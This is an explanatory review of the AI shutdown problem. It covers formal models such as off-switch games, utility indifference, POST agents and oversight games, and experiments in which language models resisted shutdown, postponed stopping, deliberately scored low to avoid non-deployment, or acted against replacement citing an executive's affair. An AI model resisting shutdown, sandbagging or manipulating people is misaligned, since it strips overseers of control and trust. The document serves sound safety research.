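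This is a fair diagnosis of the example, but critics answer that people wanted corrigibility because they don't expect to get the prior right. If they could write down a learning rule that was sure to arrive at human values given enough evidence, they wouldn't need an off switch to protect them from it. They hoped that an agent's uncertainty would make it let people fix it even if its learning rule was flawed, but the problem of fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't do this.

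The critics seem to be right. A safeguard that works only when the prior is right fails when the prior is wrong, which is the situation it was meant for. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. We would never want to stop an AI that had a perfect rule for learning human values. But if its programmers left a line of code out of that rule, the AI wouldn't let them put it back, because the corrected rule would lead to a different goal and the AI would have the usual reason to resist that change.

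Learning values may still be easier than writing them down. Russell compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing an algorithm that provably finds the root is progress over guessing the answer, even though it replaces the original problem with that of designing the algorithm. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think this makes the agent easier to shut down.

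Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a small error would matter. Russell suggests that if the prior excludes the true function but includes one that differs by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. That follows if the difference is measured by how much people lose. By other measures, a robot that understood everything about a boiler except that it was burning gas would also be only slightly wrong, yet it could blow up the house. Yudkowsky expects any rule we now know how to state to arrive at a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

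Alexander doesn't pick a winner, but thinks the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Carey's games show that this can happen, and it is harder to rule out because opposite explanations can fit the same behaviour. Russell accepts that people are irrational and inconsistent, and concludes that robots will probably need much better cognitive models of humans to learn from them. If those models improve as fast as AI does, uncertain agents might remain safe enough to use while people work on something better.

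### Right, wrong or permanently unsure

An agent that has learned all it can may be right or wrong about what people want, or still unsure. Suppose a robot has learned all it can about whether to vacuum while people are at home. The job is worth 1 if the noise doesn't matter and −2 if it does. People stop 95 per cent of bad jobs and 5 per cent of good ones. In the unsure case, they may instead simply be afraid of noise, and the robot can't tell whether they are.

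| What the robot has learned | What it makes of a press | Result of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: noise doesn't matter | A mistake | +1 |
| An error: noise matters, but it is sure that it doesn't | A mistake | −2 |
| Neither: it gives a 30 per cent chance that noise matters | No evidence either way | −2 if noise matters, +1 if not |

A robot that has learned what people want does them no harm by ignoring a shutdown command. If they want a machine to stop when told, even when they are mistaken, the robot will have learned that too and will stop. But ignoring a command is harmless only if the robot also knows the relevant facts, such as whether a wire runs under the carpet.

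In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defines a *settled* agent as one that expects no benefit from human intervention, either as information about its goal or as a way to catch its own errors. For a settled agent, the chance that people will intervene is purely a loss, so it has an incentive to reduce that chance. An agent that is uncertain of its goal has the opposite incentive, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated and it takes people's interventions to be reasonably rational. Clark conjectures that agents will be settled by default, but no result yet shows this.

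By this definition, an agent that knows its goal perfectly can still have a reason to defer. Suppose a robot has a 5 per cent chance of botching a job, and people stop 95 per cent of botched jobs and 5 per cent of good ones. If a good job is worth 1, the robot should defer whenever a botched job would lose more than 1. If practice reduces its error rate to 0.5 per cent, it should defer only when a botched job would lose more than about 10.5. Its reason to defer therefore weakens as it becomes more skilled, even if it already knows exactly what people want.

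The robot that is still unsure believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the person is right, but it ignores the press because carrying on has an average value of 0.7 − 0.6, or +0.1. Nothing it has observed favours either explanation, so that 30 per cent comes entirely from its prior. If 50 per cent would have been a better estimate, carrying on loses 0.5 on average. Whether the robot's policy harms people therefore depends on a number that its designers chose and that no amount of experience will correct.

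According to an argument on Arbital, designers cannot keep an agent deferential by giving it a question about its goal that it can never answer. The agent has a reason to defer only if it believes that people would act differently depending on the answer, but then it could learn the answer by watching them. If people would act the same way whatever the answer, the agent can do what they would have done, or find something better, without shutting down. This argument has one gap, because people may discover what they want only if they are left to themselves, and an agent that stayed on to watch might prevent that.

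The robot that has settled on an error does the most harm, and it is just as confident as the one that has learned the truth. People try to stop the mistaken robot in 95 per cent of its jobs and the correct one in 5 per cent. Anyone who kept count would soon suspect that something was wrong with the mistaken robot. But a robot that assigns zero probability to being wrong about the noise in people's commands can only conclude from the same count that people are very bad at using the switch.

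## Designs that keep an agent from explaining shutdowns away

A robot that can always attribute a shutdown to human error will learn nothing from being stopped. Its designers can limit what it may conclude about people, give it better evidence of why someone stopped it, make it stop regardless of what it believes, or train it to ask at the right moments. Each approach has a drawback, because people sometimes stop actions that were good for them.

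### Fixing the meaning of a press

The simplest limit is a fixed likelihood ratio. The designers might decide that a press is always 19 times as likely when the action is bad as when it is good, which is correct for the reliable person in the running example. Every press then raises the probability that the job is bad from 0.10 to 0.68. With *L* = 2, the robot should stop whenever the ratio is at least 4.5, so it obeys every press, whereas the robot that judged each job separately obeyed only the first.

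Compared with an agent that always acts, one that always obeys shutdown commands gains 0.145 per proposal with a reliable person and loses 0.35 with a careless one. If 20 per cent of people are careless, it gains 0.046 on average. An agent that knew who was careless and ignored only them would gain 0.116. Designers who choose the agent that always obeys give up the difference of 0.07 so that it never ignores a reliable person by mistake.

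Always obeying beats always acting as long as fewer than 29 per cent of people are careless. If a bad job loses 5 instead of 2, the limit rises to 68 per cent. A looser rule would let the agent learn about people but cap the probability it assigns to carelessness at 0.29. With *L* = 2, that cap is just low enough to make the agent obey every press, and the agent can still come to trust someone more. The burn-in period that Milli and colleagues propose, in which a robot obeys every order, works like a temporary version of the fixed ratio.

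A fixed ratio doesn't help if the agent is too sure of its action. If the agent starts with a 1 per cent probability that the job is bad, a press raises that to only 16 per cent, and the agent carries on. If the probability starts at zero, a press leaves it at zero, whatever the ratio.

The agent may also learn false things about reward. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it underrates noise, in which case every noisy job is bad. After two presses in a row, it is 98 per cent sure that it does, although a careless person presses twice in a row a quarter of the time. To avoid this, the designers could use the fixed ratio only to decide whether the agent stops, and let it learn from a more accurate model. But then its obedience no longer follows from what it believes, and it may have a reason to get around the rule.

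### Better evidence about why someone pressed

Designers can give the agent better evidence instead of restricting its conclusions. The table compares three arrangements for people who each have a 20 per cent chance of being careless, with *L* = 2. It assumes that mistakes are independent, both between people and between one person's two answers.

| Who can stop the job | Bad jobs stopped | Good jobs stopped | Gain over always acting |
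|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86% | 14% | 0.05 |
| One person, who must confirm | 77% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Two out of three people | 95% | 5% | 0.14 |

A vote among three people of unknown reliability is almost as good as a decision by one person known to be reliable, though it takes three people's time. Asking for confirmation takes less time but lets more bad jobs through, and if a bad job loses more than 9, it does more harm than good. The robot should stop while it waits for the answer, since a second press may come too late.

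Neither arrangement helps much against a shared or lasting misunderstanding, such as the false belief that a baby is asleep upstairs. A stated reason can expose this kind of error, because the robot can check it. But a robot that expects reasons may ignore a correct press that comes without one. Suppose half of the people who rightly stop a bad job give a reason that the robot can confirm, while only one in fifty of those who stop a good job do. If the robot is unsure about the person and doesn't expect reasons, a press puts the probability of a bad job at 0.41, which is above the 1/3 threshold for obeying. If it does expect them, a confirmed reason raises the probability to 0.94, but the lack of one lowers it to 0.26, so the robot ignores the press. People often sense that something is wrong before they can say what, so a robot should probably count a confirmed reason in favor of a press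 but not count the lack of one against it.

Designers can also give the person better information. In the warehouse example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, the operator would stop the robot only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above 34 per cent, and they put it at 30 per cent. If both sides agree in advance that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator can act on the first request. Under the paper's figures, this is worth an average of 96 more per round than never asking. The robot should follow the agreement if it estimates at least a 12 per cent chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous pick.

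With better evidence, the agent still has to judge it. The faulty agent in Carey's game was certain that carrying on was best, so it would dismiss a shutdown command even if three people had confirmed and explained it.

### Overrides and indifference

An override is a small program outside the agent that halts it whenever a valid command arrives, even if the agent thinks the command is a mistake. People can check this program line by line. In Carey's game, however, forced obedience helped only as long as the agent couldn't bypass the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why an agent would try to. Code that searches for ways to make paperclips will have an incentive to remove its own shutdown function if it correctly predicts how that function will affect future paperclips.

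Checking the override is also much easier than checking the agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if some arbitrary program finishes running, and no general method can tell whether a program will finish. However, the paper argues that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

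Designers therefore also want the agent to have no reason to interfere. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines guarding against an AI's defection by having someone sit with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

The method is to compensate the agent for what it loses. Let *u* be the utility function for its task and *v* the one it should follow after a press, which for an off switch rewards being off. A forum post, *indifference utility functions*, defines the agent's utility as *u* unless a press takes effect, and as *v* + *C* if it does, where

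*C* = E[*u* | press, change fails] − E[*v* | press, change takes effect].

Suppose being off is worth 0 and *L* = 2. If a careless person presses, the agent expects to gain 0.7 from carrying on, so the compensation *C* is 0.7. If a reliable person presses, it expects to lose about 1.04, so *C* is −1.04. The agent's view of the press changes only the compensation, so it gains nothing by deciding that the press was a mistake.

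The same idea applies to other events that an agent can influence. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), a robot earns reward for serving drinks to people with wristbands and loses reward for serving anyone else. The robot can also affect who gets a wristband, and indifference removes its incentive to give out more of them so that it can sell more drinks later.

But compensation can create new incentives. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an example from Soares and colleagues in which an agent builds a small arm that will press its own shutdown button if it loses a bet. Winning gives it 20 cars, twice the normal number, and losing gives it none. An agent with this kind of compensation plans as if the button will never be pressed. Since losing always leads to a press, it plans as if it can't lose, so it favors the bet even if the chance of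 winning is tiny. If it loses, the shutdown button still works, but people get no cars.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a later version, *causal indifference*, that avoids some of these problems. The agent prepares for both a world with a press and one without, but ignores any effect its actions have on which occurs. The arm gives it no advantage, because losing the bet counts as a loss in the world without a press. Unlike the original version, causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown machinery working and to avoid building helpers that won't stop. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press.

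### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing between the two at random.

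Someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent likewise won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run. The next table adapts an example from the paper, in which an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown.

| Choice | If shut down early | If shut down late |
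|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it. Even if the agent is sure that the command is a mistake, the benefit of ignoring it would come from running longer, and the agent won't give up even one paperclip for that.

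To train such an agent, designers would reward it less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from remembering which lengths it had chosen. Thornley and colleagues have found that this works in simple reinforcement-learning agents. The designers needn't get the agent's other goals right, since the argument holds even for an agent that wants only paperclips.

The argument requires that resisting leave the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. This condition may fail if the agent treats surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power. If it expects to make 10 paperclips after resisting successfully, resisting looks better in the right-hand column, and the comparison no longer determines what the agent does. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would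 be even better evidence of power. An agent might also block a shutdown button by accident, such as by building a factory on top of it, so people should have several ways to shut it down.

The proposal seems harder to apply to a shutdown command given in words. A robot that has to stop itself may lose nothing by carrying on, in which case it has no preference and might do either. The proposal therefore works best with a switch that cuts the power unless the robot acts to prevent it. It also has a drawback for the owner, since the robot wouldn't go out of its way to avoid an accident whose only effect was to switch it off.

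### Putting deference before the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities that reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh deference.

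For example, if task payoffs always lie between −2 and 2, weights of 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1 can satisfy the paper's conditions. The agent scores +1 for deference if it waits and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. Deference has a weight of 11, so failing to wait loses the agent 22, while the most it could gain on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task combined is 21. It therefore waits even if it is certain that the person will stop a good action, and it stops when the person presses the off switch.

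This holds for any pattern of human error and for any division of information between the two sides. It removes the effect found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where giving people more information could make an agent less willing to wait. But the agent's owner bears the full loss from obedience, including 0.35 per proposal if they are careless. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. For example, if an agent always asks a person who allows only bad actions, every action it takes will be harmful.

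The priorities depend on utilities that a real agent would have to learn, perhaps imperfectly. Nayebi derives a limit on how often an imperfect agent lies, fails to wait or does something irreversible. With the weights above, if the agent plans perfectly and the error in its total utility is at most 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 9 per cent. Larger gaps between the weights lower this limit, provided the errors don't grow with them.

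The paper extends the result to many rounds, but only under conditions that few useful agents could meet. Let γ be the value the agent places now on a reward of 1 in the next round. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the four safety weights. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the four weights sum to more than four times the fourth, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that discounts future rewards so heavily would have little reason to resist shutdown anyway.

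### Training the agent when to ask

In the Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati, a control layer learns when an already trained agent should ask a human and when it should act without asking (*play*). The human can intervene only if the control layer asks and the human has chosen to oversee.

The main guarantee is that the human can't lose when the control layer gains by asking less. It assumes that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which each player's expected reward is the sum of a shared part, Φ, and a part that depends only on the other player's policy. The human's policy stays fixed, so if the control layer gains by asking less, the gain must come from Φ. The human's reward from Φ rises by the same amount. The guarantee also relies on the ask-burden assumption, that the rest of the human's reward doesn't fall when the AI asks less.

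If the two players share one reward, both assumptions hold and the guarantee is almost trivial. Overman and Bayati mainly use a version in which the shared reward consists of a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can do better by making a change that keeps the system safe. If every correction loses at most ε on the original task, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

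The assumptions are harder to justify when the rewards differ. Overman and Bayati show that the ask-burden assumption also holds in a version where the human can only allow the action or shut the system down. But this version requires the human to value the AI's actions at least as highly as the AI does, which excludes an AI that overrates a harmful action. They also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards differ slightly. In their lava experiment with separate penalties for asking and overseeing, the differences are at most 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the guarantee allows the human to lose up to 200, four times the penalty for touching lava. The trained players still avoided the lava completely, so the guarantee is of little use for judging how well the method works.

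The off-switch game is the special case in which there is only one decision, the human always oversees, and overseeing means either allowing the action or shutting the agent down. Playing then corresponds to acting at once, and asking to proposing the action and waiting. In the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent waits because it is uncertain about the human's utility, whereas here it waits because it has learned in training that asking leads to more reward. The control layer may have identified the proposed action as unsafe, but it can't choose a different one, so asking is its only way to prevent it.

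Once the agent has asked, it can't overrule the human, however it interprets the shutdown command. Under the penalties-only reward, it loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown. If the reward also includes the task, an agent that people often stop by mistake can learn to ask less, and nobody can stop it when it acts without asking. Overman and Bayati deliberately let people intervene only when the agent asks, so they could study agents that people can't easily interrupt.

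The paper's tests with two language models covered 144 simulated tasks. In the smart-lock task, the user doesn't say when the guests' access should end. Under the paper's payoffs, never asking scores −32 on average, and always asking scores about −18. Training raised the share of risky steps at which the model asked from about 85 to 99 per cent and cut the share of safe steps from 40–50 to 4 per cent, so the model mostly learned to stop asking needlessly. The designers had labelled the risks and set the penalties in advance. A danger they had overlooked would carry no penalty, so training would give the model no incentive to ask about it.

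### What human control requires

Carey and Everitt define terms that make these designs easier to compare. An agent is *obedient* if it shuts down whenever people tell it to. People are *vigilant* if they order a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue. An agent is *cautious* if people can shut it down without ending up worse off, so it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. An agent that is obedient and cautious and ensures that people are vigilant is *shutdown instructable*, and its expected value to people is at least zero.

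Unnecessary shutdown commands don't count against a person's vigilance. Someone who stops every action is perfectly vigilant, and an obedient agent would then do nothing. The definition therefore protects people from harm but doesn't guarantee that the agent is useful.

An agent is *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. Such an agent may ignore false presses. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot whose user is equally likely to enjoy talking to it, which is worth 1, or to dislike it, which is worth −1. One version does as the user asks, without manipulating them. Another manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both stop at the right times and are worth 1/2 on average, but only the first leaves the user in control. If the user came to care only about being obeyed,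 the second would be worth −1 to them, which is worse than shutting it down.

*Human Control* proves that this difference is general. An agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown through every change in what people want that doesn't make them less vigilant. Suppose a robot has correctly learned that its owner stops noisy jobs out of groundless fear, so it ignores the owner's commands to stop. If the owner then has a baby, the noise starts to matter, but the robot may go on ignoring the same command.

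By these definitions, none of the older designs is safe without strong assumptions. Utility indifference makes an agent obey the commands it actually receives, but only if indifference to a press is enough to make it keep people vigilant and preserve its own ability to stop. Causal indifference needs a similar assumption about vigilance, but requires only that the agent have some way to remain able to stop. An agent in an assistance game is shutdown aligned if it knows what people want and what they can see, controls its own shutdown, and never receives a false press, a condition that excludes the people whose commands it might explain away. Nayebi's later design makes the agent obey, but the proof that the agent benefits people assumes that they are vigilant and that shutdown is harmless.

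*Human Control* proposes a more direct method, in which the agent maximises the task reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as strict constraints. But vigilance and caution depend on what people want, which designers can't yet write down. Designers could approximate vigilance by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or by training the agent to explain the plan's consequences. They could approximate caution by penalising large or irreversible effects.

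An agent doesn't need a theory of human values to obey a shutdown command, but it has to understand what shutting down means. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it might achieve nothing if the system has handed its work to other agents.

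## How language models read an instruction to stop

The agents in the formal models assign probabilities to different reward functions and kinds of people, then choose the action with the highest expected value. Language models are trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. This training doesn't require a model to keep an explicit estimate of its user's reliability. The theorems therefore can't predict how a language model will respond to a shutdown command, but they can show what it would have to believe for its response to make sense.

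A language model can also reason in words about why someone told it to stop. It may write that the user has probably spotted a bug, or that the message looks fake, and then act accordingly. These reasons resemble the explanations a Bayesian agent would compare, although they may not cause the model's behaviour.

Unlike the agent in the off-switch game, a language model that reads "stop now" often has to stop itself and may first have to work out who wrote the words. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem fits this case better. It replaces the button with a shutdown request of any kind and limits the problem to specified circumstances.

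### A shutdown notice during a maths task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, in which some models sometimes prevented a shutdown to finish a simple task. After early reports of this result in 2025, some people suspected a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examines the simpler explanation that the instructions didn't make clear whether the task or the shutdown mattered more.

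Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had instructions to keep requesting maths problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit all its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. To comply, the model had to make that request and lose its chance to submit. Any other response counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to save its answers first. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

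| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

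OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

These results count against a strong survival drive. A model that put its own survival first should have resisted when it expected to be replaced, and finishing the maths would not have removed its reason to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the model could still have a mild preference for survival, but think this environment is too noisy to measure it. The 7 per cent in the first row is also less alarming than it looks, because nobody had told the model to put shutdown first, and a user who asked for answers might well have wanted it to save them.

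The model's written reasoning suggests another explanation. Without an advance instruction, 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the notice was part of the challenge. With an advance instruction to comply, 89 per cent did. Non-compliance was much rarer with the instruction, so these runs fell from about 31 to 14 per cent of all runs. The instruction therefore reduced non-compliance both with and without this reasoning, but most of the remaining non-compliant runs included it.

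In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one of the researchers compares the model's situation to an escape room. A player reaches for a key and is told that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume that the real puzzle was to get the key without ending the game. A model that reasons this way interprets the command as an obstacle the person wants it to get around, rather than as a sign that the person has made a mistake.

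The clearer wording addresses both this suspicion and confusion about priorities, so it can't separate the two. Telling the model that shutdown comes before everything else ranks its two goals, and also makes it less likely that avoiding shutdown is the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told the model to keep requesting problems, after noticing that it sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent could reflect any of these changes.

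Some commenters thought the original warning was already clear enough. One wrote that if you were taking a quiz and had been told to let anyone who asked take your pen, you wouldn't hide the pen. Another argued that the model may well infer that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clearer wording would then stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. Someone replied that this reasoning matters much less if the model's goal comes from its instructions, since people could add a rule that shutdown takes priority. This seems right about the maths task, but the rule wouldn't help if the model had acquired a goal in training that the rule didn't override.

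### Follow-ups and their confounds

BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's, though the second result is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 3 per cent. Google DeepMind found that the clarified instructions written by Schlatter and colleagues worked less well than its own, so a model may still resist shutdown under instructions that seem clear to one researcher.

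In March 2026, Gerson and Aditya reported a similar problem with a different test in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. Models read that scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would prevent their deployment, and some then scored low. DeepSeek R1 often quoted a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and moved the consequences to a less prominent place, the share of low scores fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent for R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero for o3.

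This change clarified what the user wanted, but it also made the threat easier to overlook. *Why did my model do that?*, a 2026 post on how to investigate models' motives, calls changing the prompt by far the most effective test of a motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what the change altered. In a later exchange about the post, its authors said they were less sure that confusion explained o3's behaviour, because they couldn't read the model's full reasoning.

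A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* quotes an earlier Anthropic study in which a simulated company planned to replace a model with a better one that had the same goals. Most models still acted against the plan. Many reasoned that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had been good for the company, and some cited an executive's affair as a reason to distrust that person's judgement. This resembles the explaining away described earlier. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from such reasoning, how much from a desire to survive and how much from suspicion of the setup.

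### Six requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, come closest to varying the reason for a stop. They took recorded sessions of AI agents working on software, inserted a request to stop and observed how seven newer models responded. One request just told the model to stop. The others mentioned an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine.

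Models refused to shut down, postponed the shutdown or kept working in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions. On all three, the rate was lowest when the task had been cancelled. One would expect this if models weigh the value of finishing, because nobody is waiting for the result of a cancelled task. But the requests also differ in wording and apparent sender, so Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as only descriptive.

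They had another model classify the reasons given in non-compliant responses. The table shows the most common ones.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| No reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |

The classification had no category for the belief that a genuine sender had made a mistake. Responses based on that belief would have been classed as "other" or perhaps as putting the task first, so the results can't show how often models reasoned this way. Some non-compliance was probably a misunderstanding, since in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat cases the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

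The reasons models gave for not complying varied with the request. On Terminal-Bench, models questioned whether the request was genuine in 71 per cent of non-compliant responses to the production failure, compared with 23 per cent for the scheduled shutdown, where they more often put the task first. A model could also treat the budget warning as a deadline for finishing the task, as Kimi K3 did when it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

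Checking the signature removed some doubts but not all. On Terminal-Bench, models failed to comply in about 0.9 per cent of cases after the check confirmed the request, and in about 6 per cent of other cases. The models chose whether to check, so the check may not explain the whole difference. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

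Biyani and colleagues also tested unsigned requests. They placed the emergency-halt message either in the conversation, where the model should obey it, or inside a file or query result, where it should not. The table shows how often each model stopped on Terminal-Bench, in about 50 tests of the first kind and 32 of the second.

| Model | Message in the conversation | Message in a file or query result |
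|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% |

This comparison keeps the core message the same and changes its apparent source, although the two sets of tests were not matched task by task. Most of the models clearly distinguish a message addressed to them from the same message in their data. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes this distinction only weakly, so anyone who could edit its files could often stop it. The content of the message also matters. Fable 5 almost always obeyed the unsigned emergency halt in the conversation, but failed to stop for 70 per cent of unsigned budget warnings.

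The models may also have suspected they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average rating was 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as for a separate set of real transcripts. Using real sessions therefore makes a test less obvious, though the ratings don't measure what the tested model believed.

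### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its model should behave, lets Claude disagree strongly with an attempt to correct or stop it and say so through legitimate channels. Claude may also refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. But if someone with the authority to direct Claude tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent this. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the duty not to undermine human oversight as one for the current period of AI development.

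OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case, and to stay faithful to human intent and oversight. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says the new version adds a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model.

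Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of its new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A stop instruction that looks like a mistake would be a more useful example.

A model that follows a rule of stopping while voicing disagreement stops whether or not it believes the command is right. The household robot that judged each job separately obeyed the first of three presses and then decided that the person was careless. Under this rule, it could still reach that conclusion and tell the person, but it would stop all three times.

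A robot that objects after stopping can recover some of the value lost to false presses, provided the person can restart the job. In the earlier example with *L* = 2 and a 20 per cent chance that the person is careless, always obeying gains 0.046 per job compared with always acting. If the robot's objections reverse half of the false presses and a tenth of the correct ones, the gain doubles to 0.092. If they reverse half of both, it falls to 0.023. Objecting helps only if it reverses false presses at least 1.4 times as often as correct ones, so a model that can argue equally well for good and bad actions should object sparingly.

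Even with the rule, the model must still infer whether a command is genuine. A model that mistakes a real command for a forgery can break the rule while believing it is following it. This matters in practice, since suspicion was the most common stated reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that even a firmly worded instruction is only one more consideration for a model to weigh. People can instead stop the conventional software that carries out the model's output, for instance by revoking its credentials. This works like the overrides described earlier.

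### An experiment that varies only the reason

None of these experiments varies only the reason for a stop, and Biyani and colleagues' six requests don't include an accident or a test. Researchers could adapt their method to do this. Every version would insert the same signed message at the same point in the same session, and only an earlier line would differ. In one version, the sender has just reviewed the model's work with a colleague. In another, the sender has complained that the stop key is too close to the save key. In a third, the sender has mentioned a planned drill of the shutdown procedure, and in a fourth, the line gives no clue to the reason. The second version should only suggest that the stop might be an accident, because saying so outright would in effect withdraw the command.

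Half of the sessions would contain a serious fault in the model's work. After the model responded, the researchers would ask how likely it thought such a fault was. A model that treated the command as evidence of a fault should report a higher probability after the review than after the possible slip, and should stop more often after the review. A model that followed the rule could report the same two probabilities but stop equally often in both cases. The drill would help show what a model does when it suspects a test, since the right response to a drill is to stop. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it often suspected a puzzle.

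The experiment would have to be large. If models fail to stop 1 per cent of the time in one version and 2 per cent in another, researchers would need about 2,300 independent tests of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
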